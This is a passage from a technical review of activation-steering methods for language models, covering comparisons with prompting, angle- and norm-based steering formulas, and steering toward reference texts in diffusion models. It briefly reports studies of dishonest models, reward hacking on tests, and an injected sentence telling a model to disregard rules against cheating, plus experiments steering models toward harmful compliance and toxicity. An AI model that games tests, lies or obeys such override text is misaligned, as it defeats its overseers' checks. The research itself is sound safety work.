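A developer who wants an honest model can also tell it to be honest. Two studies from 2025 suggested that prompting works better than steering. Wu and colleagues built AxBench, which scores methods from 0 to 2 on how well they make a model write about a given concept while staying fluent and relevant. On Gemma-2-9B, prompting scored 1.08, steering with a difference of means scored 0.32, and steering with sparse-autoencoder features scored 0.19. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic compared ways of making dishonest models tell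 the truth. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of November 2025* reports that two simple interventions, fine-tuning and prompting, outperformed steering vectors.

Herbster and colleagues reply that the earlier results were due in large part to poor training examples and a poor choice of layer. They note that their target rule cut dishonest answers on MASK by 60 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for steering in the study by Wang and colleagues. Their figures support part of this explanation. Uniform steering with the same examples and layer as the target rule cut dishonest answers by about half, so most of the improvement can't come from the new rules.

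This answers the claim that steering is weak, but not the claim that prompting is better, because the researchers report no MASK score for a model that was only told to be honest. *Restoring Model Alignment via Honesty Activation Steering*, a post about the same work, also compares its results with the two earlier studies but not with such a model. In the researchers' own scenarios, an honest system prompt gave Llama a rating of 93, well above anything steering achieved, but that prompt replaced the dishonest one and so didn't have to overcome it.

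*The MASK Benchmark* directly compares prompting with a method related to steering on two models from 2023, Llama 2 7B and 13B. The second method trains small additional weights to reproduce the steered activations. Telling the model to be honest raised the honesty score by 12.2 points for the 7B model and 8.8 points for the 13B model, while training the additional weights raised it by 6.6 and 13.1 points. Neither method came close to eliminating lies.

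Whether steering or prompting works better depends partly on the behaviour. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering scored 90.8 on personality traits, while prompting the same kind of model scored 87.9. On imitating public figures, steering scored 51.4 and prompting scored 89.1. A steering vector can strengthen a tendency the model already has, but naming a person in a prompt also draws on what the model knows about them. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes prompting as a strong baseline that can offer a better balance of control and quality, particularly for introducing a concept.

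Heyman and Vandeputte compared a model's activations with and without an instruction in the prompt. They found that the instruction changes the activations of some tokens a great deal and others hardly at all. Uniform steering changes them all equally, which they suggest is why it often performs worse. Rules that bring every token to the same projection don't reproduce the instruction's uneven effect either.

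Steering can be trained to imitate the effect of a prompt, with a separate strength for each token and an intervention at every layer. This method scored 1.12 on the AxBench test for Gemma-2-9B, slightly above prompting. It also beat prompting at producing personality traits in all three models tested, at equal coherence. It did not consistently beat prompting on instructions about format, such as the number of sections in an answer.

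Combining prompting and steering can also give higher compliance with those format instructions than either method alone. Gemma-2-9B complied 85.7 per cent of the time with a prompt, at most 71.9 per cent with steering, and up to 93.1 per cent with both. For the smaller Phi-3-mini, the figures were 72.5, 69.0 and 89.8 per cent, though combining the methods slightly reduced coherence.

The strongest argument for steering is that another prompt can't simply cancel it. In the reward-hacking experiments, written rules against cheating worked about as well as steering, but most of the improvement disappeared when Meek and colleagues added a sentence to the task telling the model to disregard any rule that stopped it passing the tests. They did not try this on the steered model, so the experiment does not show whether that sentence would also weaken steering.

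The honesty experiments partly fill this gap, because steering worked against an explicit instruction to deceive. However, they did not test a competing instruction to be honest. A fair test would compare a counter-instruction, steering, and the two combined on the same hostile prompts, with each setting adjusted to cause the same loss of capability.

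## Setting how far each activation is moved

Capping and the target rule set an activation's projection, but the same projection means close alignment in a short activation and weak alignment in a long one. Adding a fixed vector has the same drawback. For example, if two activations have a cosine score of 0.1 and norms of 100 and 50, adding 20v raises their projections from 10 to 30 and from 5 to 25, and their cosine scores to 0.29 and 0.45. The shorter activation turns much further towards v, even though the behaviour doesn't require a larger turn. Several newer methods therefore choose the angle first and calculate the change from it.

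### The smallest addition that reaches a target

Let a be the projection of h onto v, and let B be the length of everything in h that is perpendicular to v, so that ‖h‖² = a² + B². Adding αv changes a but not B. For the new cosine score to equal a target s, we need

(a + α) / √((a + α)² + B²) = s

and solving for α gives

α = sB/√(1 − s²) − a

For the activation with norm 100, a = 10 and B = √(100² − 10²) = 99.5. A target cosine of 0.3 requires α = 0.3 × 99.5/√0.91 − 10 = 21.3. For the activation with norm 50, α is half as large, 10.6. The required α rises steeply with the target. For the longer activation, it is 47 for a cosine of 0.5 and 195 for 0.9, and no finite α gives a cosine of 1. Moving activations to the same angle doesn't guarantee the same effect on behaviour, because the response to steering is S-shaped and depends on how likely the behaviour was to begin with.

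*PIXEL* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula but never lets α go below zero. An activation with a norm of 100 and a cosine score of 0.5 would need α = −22.8 to reach 0.3, so PIXEL leaves it unchanged. It steers a single token at or next to the end of the prompt, at one layer or a few neighbouring ones, after testing each layer to see where steering helps. It can use targets as high as 0.85 and 0.9 because it changes only one token, and the model can still process the rest of the prompt normally. At a cosine of 0.9, the reference direction makes up 81 per cent of the activation's squared length, which would probably ruin the text if it happened at every token.

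Yu and colleagues tested whether the formula matters by replacing it with a fixed strength of 1. On TruthfulQA, Llama-3-8B chose the true answer 28.7 per cent of the time without steering, 35.2 per cent with the fixed strength and 46.3 per cent with the formula. Qwen2-7B's refusal score on unsafe requests rose from 0.38 to 0.42 with the fixed strength and to 0.66 with the formula.

However, nobody tuned the fixed strength. In the paper, the direction is the sum of two perpendicular vectors of length one, so a strength of 1 adds a vector of length 1.4 to any activation. Reaching a cosine of 0.9 takes a vector about twice as long as the activation. The fixed version may therefore have done worse simply because it was much weaker. Yu and colleagues also report good results over a wide range of targets between 0.6 and 1. Going from 0.6 to 0.9 triples the length of the added vector in the example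 above, so hitting an exact value can't matter much here.

### Rotating instead of adding

Adding a vector to an activation lengthens it as well as turning it, while rotation only turns it. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) gives three reasons to prefer rotation. First, norms grow from layer to layer, so a strength that suits one layer is wrong for another, while an angle means the same thing at every layer. Second, current models normalise activations before attention and the MLP, so mainly their direction remains. Third, if the norm is held fixed, the older operations become special cases of rotation: adding αv, a multiple of the reference direction v, turns an activation towards v but never past it, and removing the component along v leaves the activation at 90 degrees to v.

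Angular Steering rotates within one fixed plane. Its first axis, b₁, is the reference direction, and its second, b₂, is a perpendicular direction that captures how the candidate directions vary across layers. If p is the part of h that lies in this plane, then

h′ = h − p + ‖p‖(cos θ b₁ + sin θ b₂)

Steering changes neither the activation's norm nor its component outside the plane. Take h = (3, 4, 12), where the first two entries lie in the plane and the reference direction is along the first axis. Its norm is 13, so its cosine score is 3/13 ≈ 0.23. Steering to θ = 0° gives (5, 0, 12), which has a cosine score of 5/13 ≈ 0.38. This activation can't score any higher, because its component in the plane has length 5. The method therefore can't guarantee a chosen cosine score.

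Vu and Nguyen illustrate this control by asking Qwen2.5-7B to create a hoax website while steering its activations to different angles. The model refused at 20° (cosine 0.94), described a fictional example at 100° (−0.17), complied at 200° (−0.94), and suggested a website about spotting misinformation instead at 300° (0.5). As the cosine falls, the answers go from refusal to the alternative website, then the fictional example, then compliance, so this example gives no sign that the second axis adds anything.

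The formula rotates the in-plane part to a chosen angle, whatever its angle was before. *Selective Steering* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) instead rotates it by a chosen angle, so rotating (3, 4, 12) by 90° gives (−4, 3, 12). This preserves the differences between activations, which the formula erases within the plane. Dang and Ngo also rotate only at layers where the average activations of the two contrasting groups have projections with opposite signs, reasoning that other layers don't yet represent the behaviour clearly.

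Spherical steering uses a different plane for each activation, the one that contains both h and v, so it can reach any target. If u is the unit vector along the perpendicular part of h, then

h′ = ‖h‖(s v + √(1 − s²) u)

With v = (1, 0, 0) and a target of 0.8, the activation (3, 4, 0) becomes (4, 3, 0). The smallest addition would give (5.33, 4, 0), which points in exactly the same direction but is a third longer. The difference is in the perpendicular part: rotation shrinks it from 4 to 3, while addition leaves it alone. For the activation with norm 100 and cosine 0.1, whose perpendicular part starts at 99.5, the two methods compare as follows:

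| Target cosine | α needed | Norm after adding | Perpendicular part after rotating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21.3 | 104 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 47.4 | 115 | 87 |
| 0.7 | 87.5 | 139 | 71 |
| 0.9 | 195.4 | 228 | 44 |

### Whether the norm should stay fixed

Aparin and Gaintseva compared six methods that differ in whether they keep the norm and whether they give every token the same cosine score:

| Method | Keeps the norm | Same score for every token |
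|---|---|---|
| Fixed addition | No | No |
| Fixed addition, then rescaling to the old norm | Yes | No |
| Matched addition (the formula for α above) | No | Yes |
| Spherical steering | Yes | Yes |
| Rotation towards v by a fixed angle | Yes | No |
| Spherical steering, then multiplying the norm by β | Only if β = 1 | Yes |

The experiments steered seven models towards truthfulness, positive sentiment or non-toxic text. Steering was applied at every token, at one layer three-quarters of the way up the model. For the methods with a fixed strength or angle, a search found the value that gave the right score on average.

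They measured damage by perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy, so a perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The table gives the ratio of steered to unsteered perplexity, and the change in the target behaviour in percentage points, for spherical steering with the norm unchanged and with the norm 20 per cent larger.

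| Target cosine | Perplexity ratio, β = 1 | β = 1.2 | Behaviour, β = 1 | β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | +6.7 | +7.3 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | +3.5 | +4.8 |

At a target of 0.7, letting the norm grow by 20 per cent improved perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed the behaviour little. The result held in all 70 test splits. Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that the angle controls the concept while the norm controls stability, and that strictly preserving the norm is often the wrong choice under strong steering.

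The finding matters less in practice than a reader might expect from the 1.8. A perplexity ratio of 84 means that the steered model typically gives the correct next token about 1/84 of its normal probability, so neither version is usable at 0.7. A target of 0.3 changes behaviour more, and the norm makes almost no difference there. The only target someone might consider where a longer activation helps is 0.5, and it helps only a little. These ratios are also averages across models, so the worst models strongly influence them. For Llama-3.1-70B alone, the ratio at 0.7 fell from 453 to 282.

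Increasing an activation's norm reduces the influence of later layers relative to what the residual stream already contained, which may help when steering has distorted those layers' input. The next layer normalises its input, so it computes the same output if the activation is multiplied by 1.2. But that output is then added to the residual stream, which isn't normalised, and a fixed output turns a long activation less than a short one. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest a different explanation, that a longer activation has room for other information as well as the steered concept, but scaling an activation doesn't change the proportions of what it contains.

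Other results are hard to reconcile with the idea that preserving the norm keeps steering stable. Rescaling activations to their original norm after a fixed addition made almost no difference. Rotation by a fixed angle raised perplexity far more than the rescaled addition, although both preserve the norm. One possible cause is the attention sink at the first token in Llama and Qwen, where the activation has a very large norm. Adding 20v to an activation with a norm of 5,000 turns it by about 0.2 degrees, while a rule that specifies an angle turns it as far as any other activation. Leaving the first token unsteered would be an easy way to test this explanation.

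Whether to preserve the norm also depends on where one steers. Vu and Nguyen steer just after each normalisation, so the changed activation goes straight into attention or the MLP with nothing to correct its length. Keeping the norm is a sensible precaution there. Aparin and Gaintseva changed the residual stream, which later layers normalise before using. In the residual stream, matched addition is the better default for strong steering, because it gives the same angle as rotation and did much less damage at high targets in these tests.

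### Steering as far as normal activations go

A target cosine still has to come from somewhere, and the same target may be modest for one behaviour and extreme for another. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, let the examples set the limit. They record activations at the last prompt token for prompts on which the model shows the behaviour, and treat the region these activations occupy as normal. Their rule adds as much of the steering vector as possible without leaving that region:

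1. Keep only the main directions of variation, which together account for 40 per cent of the variance.
2. Measure the distance from the centre of the target group in standard deviations, allowing for correlations between directions (the Mahalanobis distance).
3. Set the boundary at the distance that contains 95 per cent of the target group.
4. Solve for the largest α that keeps the steered activation inside the boundary. If no α does, use the one that brings it closest to the centre.

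Suppose the target group is centred at (5, 0) with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, the boundary is at a distance of 2 from the centre, and v = (1, 0). The rule moves each activation in this example to the far edge of the group, at (7, 0). An activation at (0, 0) therefore gets α = 7, one at (4, 0) gets α = 3, and one at (9, 0), which is already past the edge, gets α = −2. Even an activation at the centre of the group gets α = 2. Unlike PIXEL, which makes the smallest change that reaches its target, this method makes the largest change that keeps the activation within the target group's boundary.

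Vogels and colleagues tested six models on open-ended writing with three sets of prompts. They compared their method with adding the difference of means at strengths of 1 and 1.5, and with MERA, which raises low projections to a set limit much as capping does. The first column gives the share of unwanted answers that steering corrected, which is negative when steering made things worse. All figures are averages over the six models.

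| Method | Corrected | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| In-Distribution Steering | 0.55 | 4.7 |
| Fixed, strength 1 | 0.32 | 4.3 |
| Fixed, strength 1.5 | 0.27 | 4.6 |
| MERA | 0.18 | 7.7 |

In-Distribution Steering corrected far more answers than MERA and raised perplexity only slightly. MERA sometimes reduced the text to fragments, but its limit came from a dataset of spam messages, so this is hardly a fair comparison.

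The adaptive method also steered harder than the fixed one, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of adapting the strength. On Gemma-2-2B, its average strength was 1.5 to 4 times that of the fixed method. The two did about equally well (0.92 and 0.93) on the refusal prompts, where their strengths were closest. The strengths differed most on prompts about short-sighted rewards, where the adaptive method corrected 0.22 of the answers and the fixed one 0.02, but raising the fixed strength to 1.5 also gave 0.22. For this model, much of the adaptive method's benefit seems to be that it avoids tuning the strength for each task. The gaps are much larger on some other models, and testing a fixed strength tuned for each task would show how much of them remains.

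Keeping activations inside the normal region doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. When Vogels and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B towards correct answers on MMLU, the number of correct answers fell by almost half. The rule checks whether an activation resembles those that accompany right answers, but that resemblance doesn't make a question the model can't answer any easier.

### Steering less when the activation already aligns

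Dalili and colleagues, whose gate weakens steering on unfamiliar prompts, also weaken it for activations that already point towards the desired behaviour. Their reasoning is that such activations need little help, and pushing them further risks side effects for no gain. If c is the cosine score along the difference of means and κ sets how sharply the strength changes, they multiply the steering by

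w = 1 / (1 + exp(2κc))

They also multiply it by the angle between the activation and the difference of means. With κ = 2, the gate fully open and the overall strength at 1, an activation with a cosine score of −0.3 moves 83 degrees, one at 0 moves 45 degrees, and one at 0.3 moves 17 degrees. Spherical steering to a fixed target also moves aligned activations less, but unlike this rule, it brings every activation to the same score.

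Dalili and colleagues also vary the direction in which each activation moves. They treat steering as a Schrödinger bridge problem, which means turning the cloud of undesired activations into the cloud of desired ones while departing as little as possible from random motion. In practice, they calculate how strongly to link each undesired example to each desired one, favouring pairs that are close together. They then move a new activation towards the desired examples near it and away from the undesired ones in several small steps, recalculating the direction at each step.

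The TruthfulQA score here is the percentage of truthful answers multiplied by the percentage of informative ones, since a model can be perfectly truthful by saying nothing useful. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Unsteered | Fixed addition | Spherical steering | Bridge method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 29.1 | 37.9 | 37.7 | 40.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 36.9 | 63.2 | 60.8 | 66.4 |
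| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.0 | 61.0 | 63.5 | 68.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.8 | 67.7 | 61.4 | 69.7 |

The bridge method had the highest average on all four models. It beat the best of the seven other steering methods by 4.6 points on Llama but by only 0.3 to 1.2 on the others, where scores varied by one or two points between repeated runs. The Llama result also fits the reasoning behind the rule, since spherical steering made more answers truthful than the bridge method did (86.9 against 82.8 per cent) but fewer informative (76.0 against 84.9). When Dalili and colleagues removed w from their own method, answers became less informative, which suggests that moving aligned activations less preserves useful detail.

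Because several parts changed at once, the lead over spherical steering can't be attributed to w alone. When both methods used the same simple gate on Llama, the bridge method's lead shrank to 1.9 points (63.6 against 61.7). The extra calculations slowed generation by 32 per cent. Using a quarter of the examples and two steps reduced the slowdown to 7 per cent but lowered the score by 1.8 points.

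### Choosing where to land

Many activations share the same norm and the same cosine score with v, so fixing both still leaves a choice. Spherical steering picks the nearest one. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, argue that the nearest isn't always the safest, because a model's other concepts are not spread evenly over all directions. They call the target cosine the alignment budget, and within that budget they minimise

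damage = (h′ − h)ᵀ Σ (h′ − h)

The matrix Σ is computed from 100,000 tokens of ordinary activations and puts a large penalty on movement along directions that the model uses heavily. For example, let v = (1, 0, 0) and h = (0, 0.6, 0.8), with a budget of 0.6. Spherical steering gives (0.6, 0.48, 0.64). If a change along the second axis is penalized ten times as much as one along the third, the best choice is about (0.6, 0.57, 0.56). This changes the second entry less and the third more, which reduces the damage outside v from 0.17 to 0.07. If all directions are penalized equally, the best choice is identical to the result of spherical steering.

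An experiment by Aparin and Gaintseva supports the assumption that moving activations in some directions harms the model's predictions more than moving them in others. Starting from the spherical solution, they rotated the part of the activation perpendicular to the reference direction, keeping the activation's norm and cosine score fixed. A rotation of 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) raised perplexity by 15 to 21 per cent in random directions and by 32 to 43 per cent along the main directions of variation.

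Even so, the weighting achieved little in practice. Nguyen and colleagues steered four models towards complying with harmful requests and measured accuracy on six small benchmarks, averaging over a range of strengths:

| Model | Compliance: spherical | Weighted | Accuracy: spherical | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7 | 52.1 | 66.0 | 65.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.7 | 54.8 | 60.1 | 60.4 |
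| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.6 | 6.9 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.3 | 19.5 | 71.9 | 72.2 |

The largest difference is about two points, on benchmarks of 100 questions each. The weighted method kept accuracy up to 20 per cent higher than fixed addition did at the same rate of compliance. Since spherical steering performs almost as well as the weighted method, most of that advantage probably comes from rotating each activation to a set angle.

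Nguyen and colleagues also report that their measure of damage predicts the drop in accuracy, with correlations stronger than −0.9 on all six benchmarks. But they varied the damage largely by changing the steering strength. Stronger steering moves activations further and lowers accuracy, so an unweighted distance might predict the drop just as well.

### Learning the strength from examples

All of these rules derive the strength from geometry. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, learn it from the outputs they want. They keep the steering direction v fixed and calculate the strength for each token as

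α = c · h + d

where training adjusts the vector c and the number d, separately at each layer, to make ten example answers more likely. The strength is thus a projection onto a second direction, chosen for its effect on the output instead of its ability to detect the behaviour. It can even change sign within one answer. In a demonstration with Llama-3.1-8B, the model filled in two fields of a structured document with opposite sentiments and left a third field unchanged.

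Across 11 tasks and four models, the learned strength beat the best fixed strength in nearly every case. Hsu and colleagues also tried DSAS, which scales a fixed strength by a probe's output. It did about as well as fixed steering or worse, so making the strength depend on the activation is not enough by itself to improve on fixed steering.

The comparison is uneven because the learned version fits thousands of numbers per layer to the example answers, while the fixed method uses the same examples to choose only one. On several tasks, the learned strengths steered the model even when v was a random direction, although less well than with a proper one. Some of the learned version's apparent advantage may therefore come from ordinary training on the task rather than better control of a known direction.

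## Using a reference text in place of a direction

A researcher can use a whole text, such as a glowing film review, as the target instead of a direction. This gives many vectors to compare with instead of one. In a model with 32 layers, a 50-token text has 1,600 activations, one per token at each layer, so the researcher must decide which of them to compare with which of the model's current activations.

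### Matching by position or by average

Position matching compares each token's activation with the activation at the same position in the reference text. Pooling averages each text's activations and compares the averages. Suppose the reference text is "house boat" and that, in a toy model, "house" always has the activation (1, 0, 0), "boat" has (0, 1, 0) and "a" has (0, 0, 1).

| Text compared with "house boat" | Average cosine by position | Cosine between averages |
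|---|---|---|
| house boat | 1 | 1 |
| boat house | 0 | 1 |
| a house boat | 0 | 0.82 |

Pooling loses word order, so it can't distinguish "boat house" from the reference "house boat". Position matching can, because it gives "boat house" a score of 0, but it also gives 0 to "a house boat", where one harmless extra word has shifted the others along. The last "boat" has no counterpart in the reference, so the score leaves it out. In a real model, pooling loses less information about order, because attention gives "boat" a different activation after "house" than before it. Averaging over a small window of neighbouring tokens is a compromise that keeps the rough order and tolerates small shifts.

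### One vector for one sentence

One can also avoid the matching problem by searching for a single vector that makes the model write the target text. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, did this with the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers and activations of 768 numbers:

1. Start with a random vector z.
2. Run the model on the target sentence, adding z to the activations at one layer.
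3. Calculate how the sentence's probability depends on z, and adjust z to raise it. The model's weights stay fixed.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to 500 times.
5. Give the model only a start token and z, and let it write.

They tried this on 256 sentences from film dialogue, books, news and Wikipedia. The table shows BLEU scores, which measure overlap in sequences of up to four words and reach 100 for an exact copy.

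| Where z is added | At every token | At the first token only |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first layer | 34.0 | not given |
| Layer 6, after attention | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Layer 7, after the MLP | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| Just before the output | 6.7 | not given |

A single addition in the middle of the model was therefore enough to reproduce almost any of these sentences. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026), a later retrospective, gives the strict definition behind this work, under which z is a steering vector for a text only if it makes the model write exactly that text. The term now usually refers to vectors for concepts. The 2022 study also tried these, using the difference between the mean optimised vectors for 100 positive and 100 negative Yelp reviews. Adding twice this difference to the vector for "the taste is excellent!" produced "the taste is unpleasant."

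The optimised vector clearly captures a sentence's wording, but it is less clear whether it also represents the meaning. Subramani and colleagues found that cosine similarities between the vectors for different sentences correlated at 0.52 with human ratings of the sentences' similarity, compared with 0.26 for averaged activations. That comparison favours the optimised vectors, which came from layer 7, while the averages came from the final layer. They also found that shuffled sentences and random tokens were harder to reproduce than real sentences, so the vector must rely partly on what the model has learned about language.

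Later work with larger models shows that a vector can store hundreds of tokens of meaningless text. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) optimised one vector that the model reads as if it were the first token of its input. With Llama-3.1-8B, such a vector could reproduce up to 1,568 tokens of a book or up to 792 tokens of randomly chosen words. The vector reduced the total prediction error by about the same amount in both cases. Book passages can be longer because the model can predict much of their wording without the vector.

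Vectors like these are also a poor way to measure how similar two texts are. *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation* (2025) notes that with the input vectors of Kuratov and colleagues, different starting points often give the same text vectors that are far apart, so a low cosine similarity between two vectors doesn't show that their texts differ. In the 2022 study, however, vectors optimised for the same sentence from eight random starting points ended up close together.

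*On the Semantic and Syntactic Information Encoded in Proto-Tokens* (Bondarenko, Palkin and Tikunov, 2026) tried to correct this with a related method that uses two input vectors. It added a reward for high cosine similarity between one of the vectors and an embedding of the text's meaning. With a small reward, the similarity stayed near zero, and with a large one, the model reproduced the text much less accurately. Requiring only that texts with similar embeddings also have similar vectors worked better and did not reduce accuracy.

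Optimising a vector takes up to 500 forward and backward passes per sentence, and using it afterwards takes almost no computation. But the method requires the exact text in advance, so it is more useful for studying a model than for controlling it.

### Pulling a text towards a reference as the model writes it

Position matching is awkward in an ordinary language model, because the later tokens of an answer don't exist yet. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) describes masked diffusion language models, which start with a row of placeholders called masks and replace them with words over many steps, often several at a time and in any order. The model processes the whole row at each step, so every position has an activation even before the model has chosen a word for it.

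Avrahami and Nachmani (2026), in *ILRR*, use this to steer towards a reference text. At each step, their method does the following:

1. Mask a copy of the reference to the same degree as the unfinished text.
2. Run both through the model.
3. At one or two chosen layers, replace each activation h of the unfinished text with h + α(A(reference) − A(h)).
4. Let the model fill in some of the masks in the unfinished text, and discard its predictions for the reference.

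A is meant to extract the general meaning and leave out the exact words. It averages the activations over a window of six neighbouring tokens, taken around the same position in each text. Suppose a window covers only two activations, (4, 1) and (2, 3), whose average is (3, 2), and the reference's average is (1, 4). With α = 0.5, both activations move by (−1, 1), to (3, 2) and (1, 4). Their average is now (2, 3), halfway to the reference's, but the difference between them is unchanged.

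With a window of one token, A(h) equals h, so α = 1 would replace each activation with the reference's. This explains why the model copied many four-word sequences from the reference and wrote less natural text with windows of up to four tokens. Larger windows greatly reduced the copying, and steering stayed strong.

The method does not compute a cosine score. The size of its correction depends on the distance between the two averages, so the correction shrinks as the texts become more alike.

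Avrahami and Nachmani tested two models, the 8-billion-parameter LLaDA and the much smaller MDLM, on 50-token continuations of openings such as "The movie". They chose toxicity as a hard target because these models rarely write toxic text unprompted. The table shows the percentage of outputs that a classifier judged to have the target property.

| Method | LLaDA: toxic | LLaDA: positive | MDLM: toxic | MDLM: positive |
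|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best alternative | 9.0 | 69.4 | 3.8 | 37.4 |
| ILRR, strongest setting | 71.2 | 100.0 | 15.9 | 65.2 |

These gains are large, but they are measured only against methods that sample several candidates and favour those that score well. The results therefore don't show that a reference text works better than a fixed direction, or better than putting the same text in the prompt. Steering along a fixed direction is also possible in these models. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) extracts a refusal direction in one pass over the prompt and applies it throughout the denoising steps.

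The reference also passes on more than the target property, because nothing cancels its topic or vocabulary in the way that a difference of means cancels what the positive and negative examples share. In one example, an insulting reference contained the words "incompetent", "clumsy", "disaster" and "burden", and all four appeared in the output. The researchers report that few four-word sequences in the output matched the reference, even at high strengths, but this measure doesn't detect the reuse of single words.

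To find out what in the reference affects the model's output, they damaged positive references in various ways. Without steering, about 30 per cent of LLaDA's outputs were positive.

| Reference | Positive outputs (%) | Fluency (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.3 | 4.2 |
| Shuffled in chunks of 10 words | 96.0 | 3.7 |
| Shuffled in chunks of 2 words | 73.3 | 2.8 |
| All words shuffled | 61.3 | 2.2 |
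| Turns negative halfway | 46.7 | 3.9 |
| Grammatical nonsense | 37.3 | 3.4 |

Shuffling the reference text in 10-word chunks made little difference, as one would expect, since most six-token windows stayed intact. With all the words shuffled, the share of positive outputs was still about twice the normal rate, so part of the effect comes from the words themselves and the rest depends on phrases that make sense. The outputs became less fluent as the word order was broken up, which suggests that the model also copies some of the reference's style.

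The extra pass over the reference doubles the computation at each step. LLaDA used 50 steps for 50 tokens, so steering required 100 passes instead of 50. Steering only the early steps worked better than steering only the late ones, so one could probably skip some of the extra passes. The same references can also be reused across prompts. For the 791 most toxic prompts in a standard test set, the researchers had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro write 20 safe references and used the three most similar to each prompt by cosine similarity. This reduced the share of toxic continuations from 40.9 to 8.0 per cent.

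A short reference can also guide a long output. For 512-token texts, the researchers stretched the corrections from references of about 60 tokens to cover the whole length, and varied the strength in waves between 0 and α. In one test with MDLM, varying the strength produced 50 per cent positive outputs at a perplexity of 82, while constant strength produced 72 per cent at a perplexity of 142. But the waves also halve the average strength, so a lower constant strength might have worked as well.

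### Using similarity to choose which words to change

*TimpaTeks* (Diandaru, Elshabrawy and colleagues, 2026) steers existing text by masking selected words and having LLaDA fill the gaps, which leaves every other word unchanged. The paper compares two ways of doing this.

Their main method, TimpaTeks, chooses words by probability. A separate 32-billion-parameter model reads the text twice, once after a neutral prompt and once after a prompt for the target, such as "You are a harsh movie critic". If Δ is the change in a word's log-probability, the chance of masking it is

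p = tanh(max(0, −Δ − 0.1) / 0.5)

A word whose log-probability falls by 0.6 has a 76 per cent chance of being masked, and a word whose log-probability rises is never masked. LLaDA then fills in the masked words, conditioned on the target prompt.

The alternative, TimpaSteer, uses activations for both steps. It averages activations over many texts about each concept, giving a target average Vₜ and a source average Vₛ at every layer. The reference at each layer is

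S = Vₜ/‖Vₜ‖ − Vₛ/‖Vₛ‖

TimpaSteer calculates the cosine similarity between each token's activation and S, then averages it over several layers. Since h · S / ‖h‖ equals cos(h, Vₜ) − cos(h, Vₛ), a negative value means that the token is closer to the source concept than to the target. The lower the value, the more likely TimpaSteer is to mask the word. LLaDA then fills in the masked words under a neutral prompt while TimpaSteer adds αS to LLaDA's activations. S reflects what many examples have in common, so TimpaSteer can transfer a subject or style but not the wording of a particular text.

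The hardest test was to rewrite each of 100 technical explanations for a five-year-old, a high-school student and a reader with a PhD. A judge model ranked the three versions from simplest to most advanced. The table shows the average difference between the judge's ranks and the intended ones.

| Method | Ranking error |
|---|---|
| Telling LLaDA to rewrite the whole text | 0.084 |
| TimpaTeks, masking every word past the threshold | 0.282 |
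| Masking random words, filling under the target prompt | 0.664 |
| TimpaSteer, masking every word past the threshold | 0.924 |

Ranking the versions at random would give an average error of 0.89, so this version of TimpaSteer did no better than chance. It still had the highest average ratings for accuracy and for preserving the original, largely because 43 per cent of its outputs were exact copies. Measuring how well a method preserves the original is only useful alongside a measure of whether the text changed as intended.

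TimpaSteer changes both how words are chosen and how they are replaced, so its failure doesn't show that cosine similarity is a bad way to choose words. The replacement step seems at least partly responsible, since even random masking did better when LLaDA filled the gaps under the target prompt (third row of the table). Diandaru and colleagues did not test the combination of choosing words by cosine similarity and replacing them under the target prompt. They suggest that a reader's level of expertise may not correspond to a single clear direction.

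TimpaTeks can also fail, mostly because it changes too little of the text. In 50 of 100 failures on film reviews and on sentences about cats and dogs, it masked too few words. In another 42, it changed the main word but not enough of the context. For example, it could change "dog" to "cat" in a sentence about a dog guiding its blind owner and leave the rest as it was.

TimpaTeks chooses words with two passes through the 32-billion-parameter model, while TimpaSteer uses only one pass through the 8-billion-parameter LLaDA. TimpaSteer then takes up to 32 steps to fill the gaps. It also needs much more tuning because it has more settings. The researchers ran 250 trials for TimpaSteer and tried only 16 configurations of TimpaTeks.

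Neither editing method works directly on every diffusion model. Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained* describes DiffusionGemma, which starts from random words instead of masks and can revise any of them at every step. An editing method for such a model would need another way to mark which words to replace and to keep the rest fixed.

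## When the score and the behaviour come apart

A direction can control a behaviour without giving a score that tracks it, or give a score that tracks the behaviour without controlling it. Low agreement between the pairs of contrasting examples can be a sign that steering will be unreliable, but most of the failures below only show up in a test designed to find them.

### Steering that works without a consistent score

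Language models often call tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, when they could answer without them. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce these unnecessary calls in five Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They told the models to begin each step with three hash marks and a heading, such as "Reasoning" or "Code". Their steering vector is the average activation at the hash marks before "Reasoning" minus the average at those before a tool's heading. At that point the model has not yet written the heading's name, so adding the vector should push it towards reasoning, and removing the vector should do the opposite. The table shows the average number of tool calls per maths problem.

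| Model | Vector added | Unsteered | Vector removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.56 | 3.90 | 4.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.35 | 1.93 | 2.25 |
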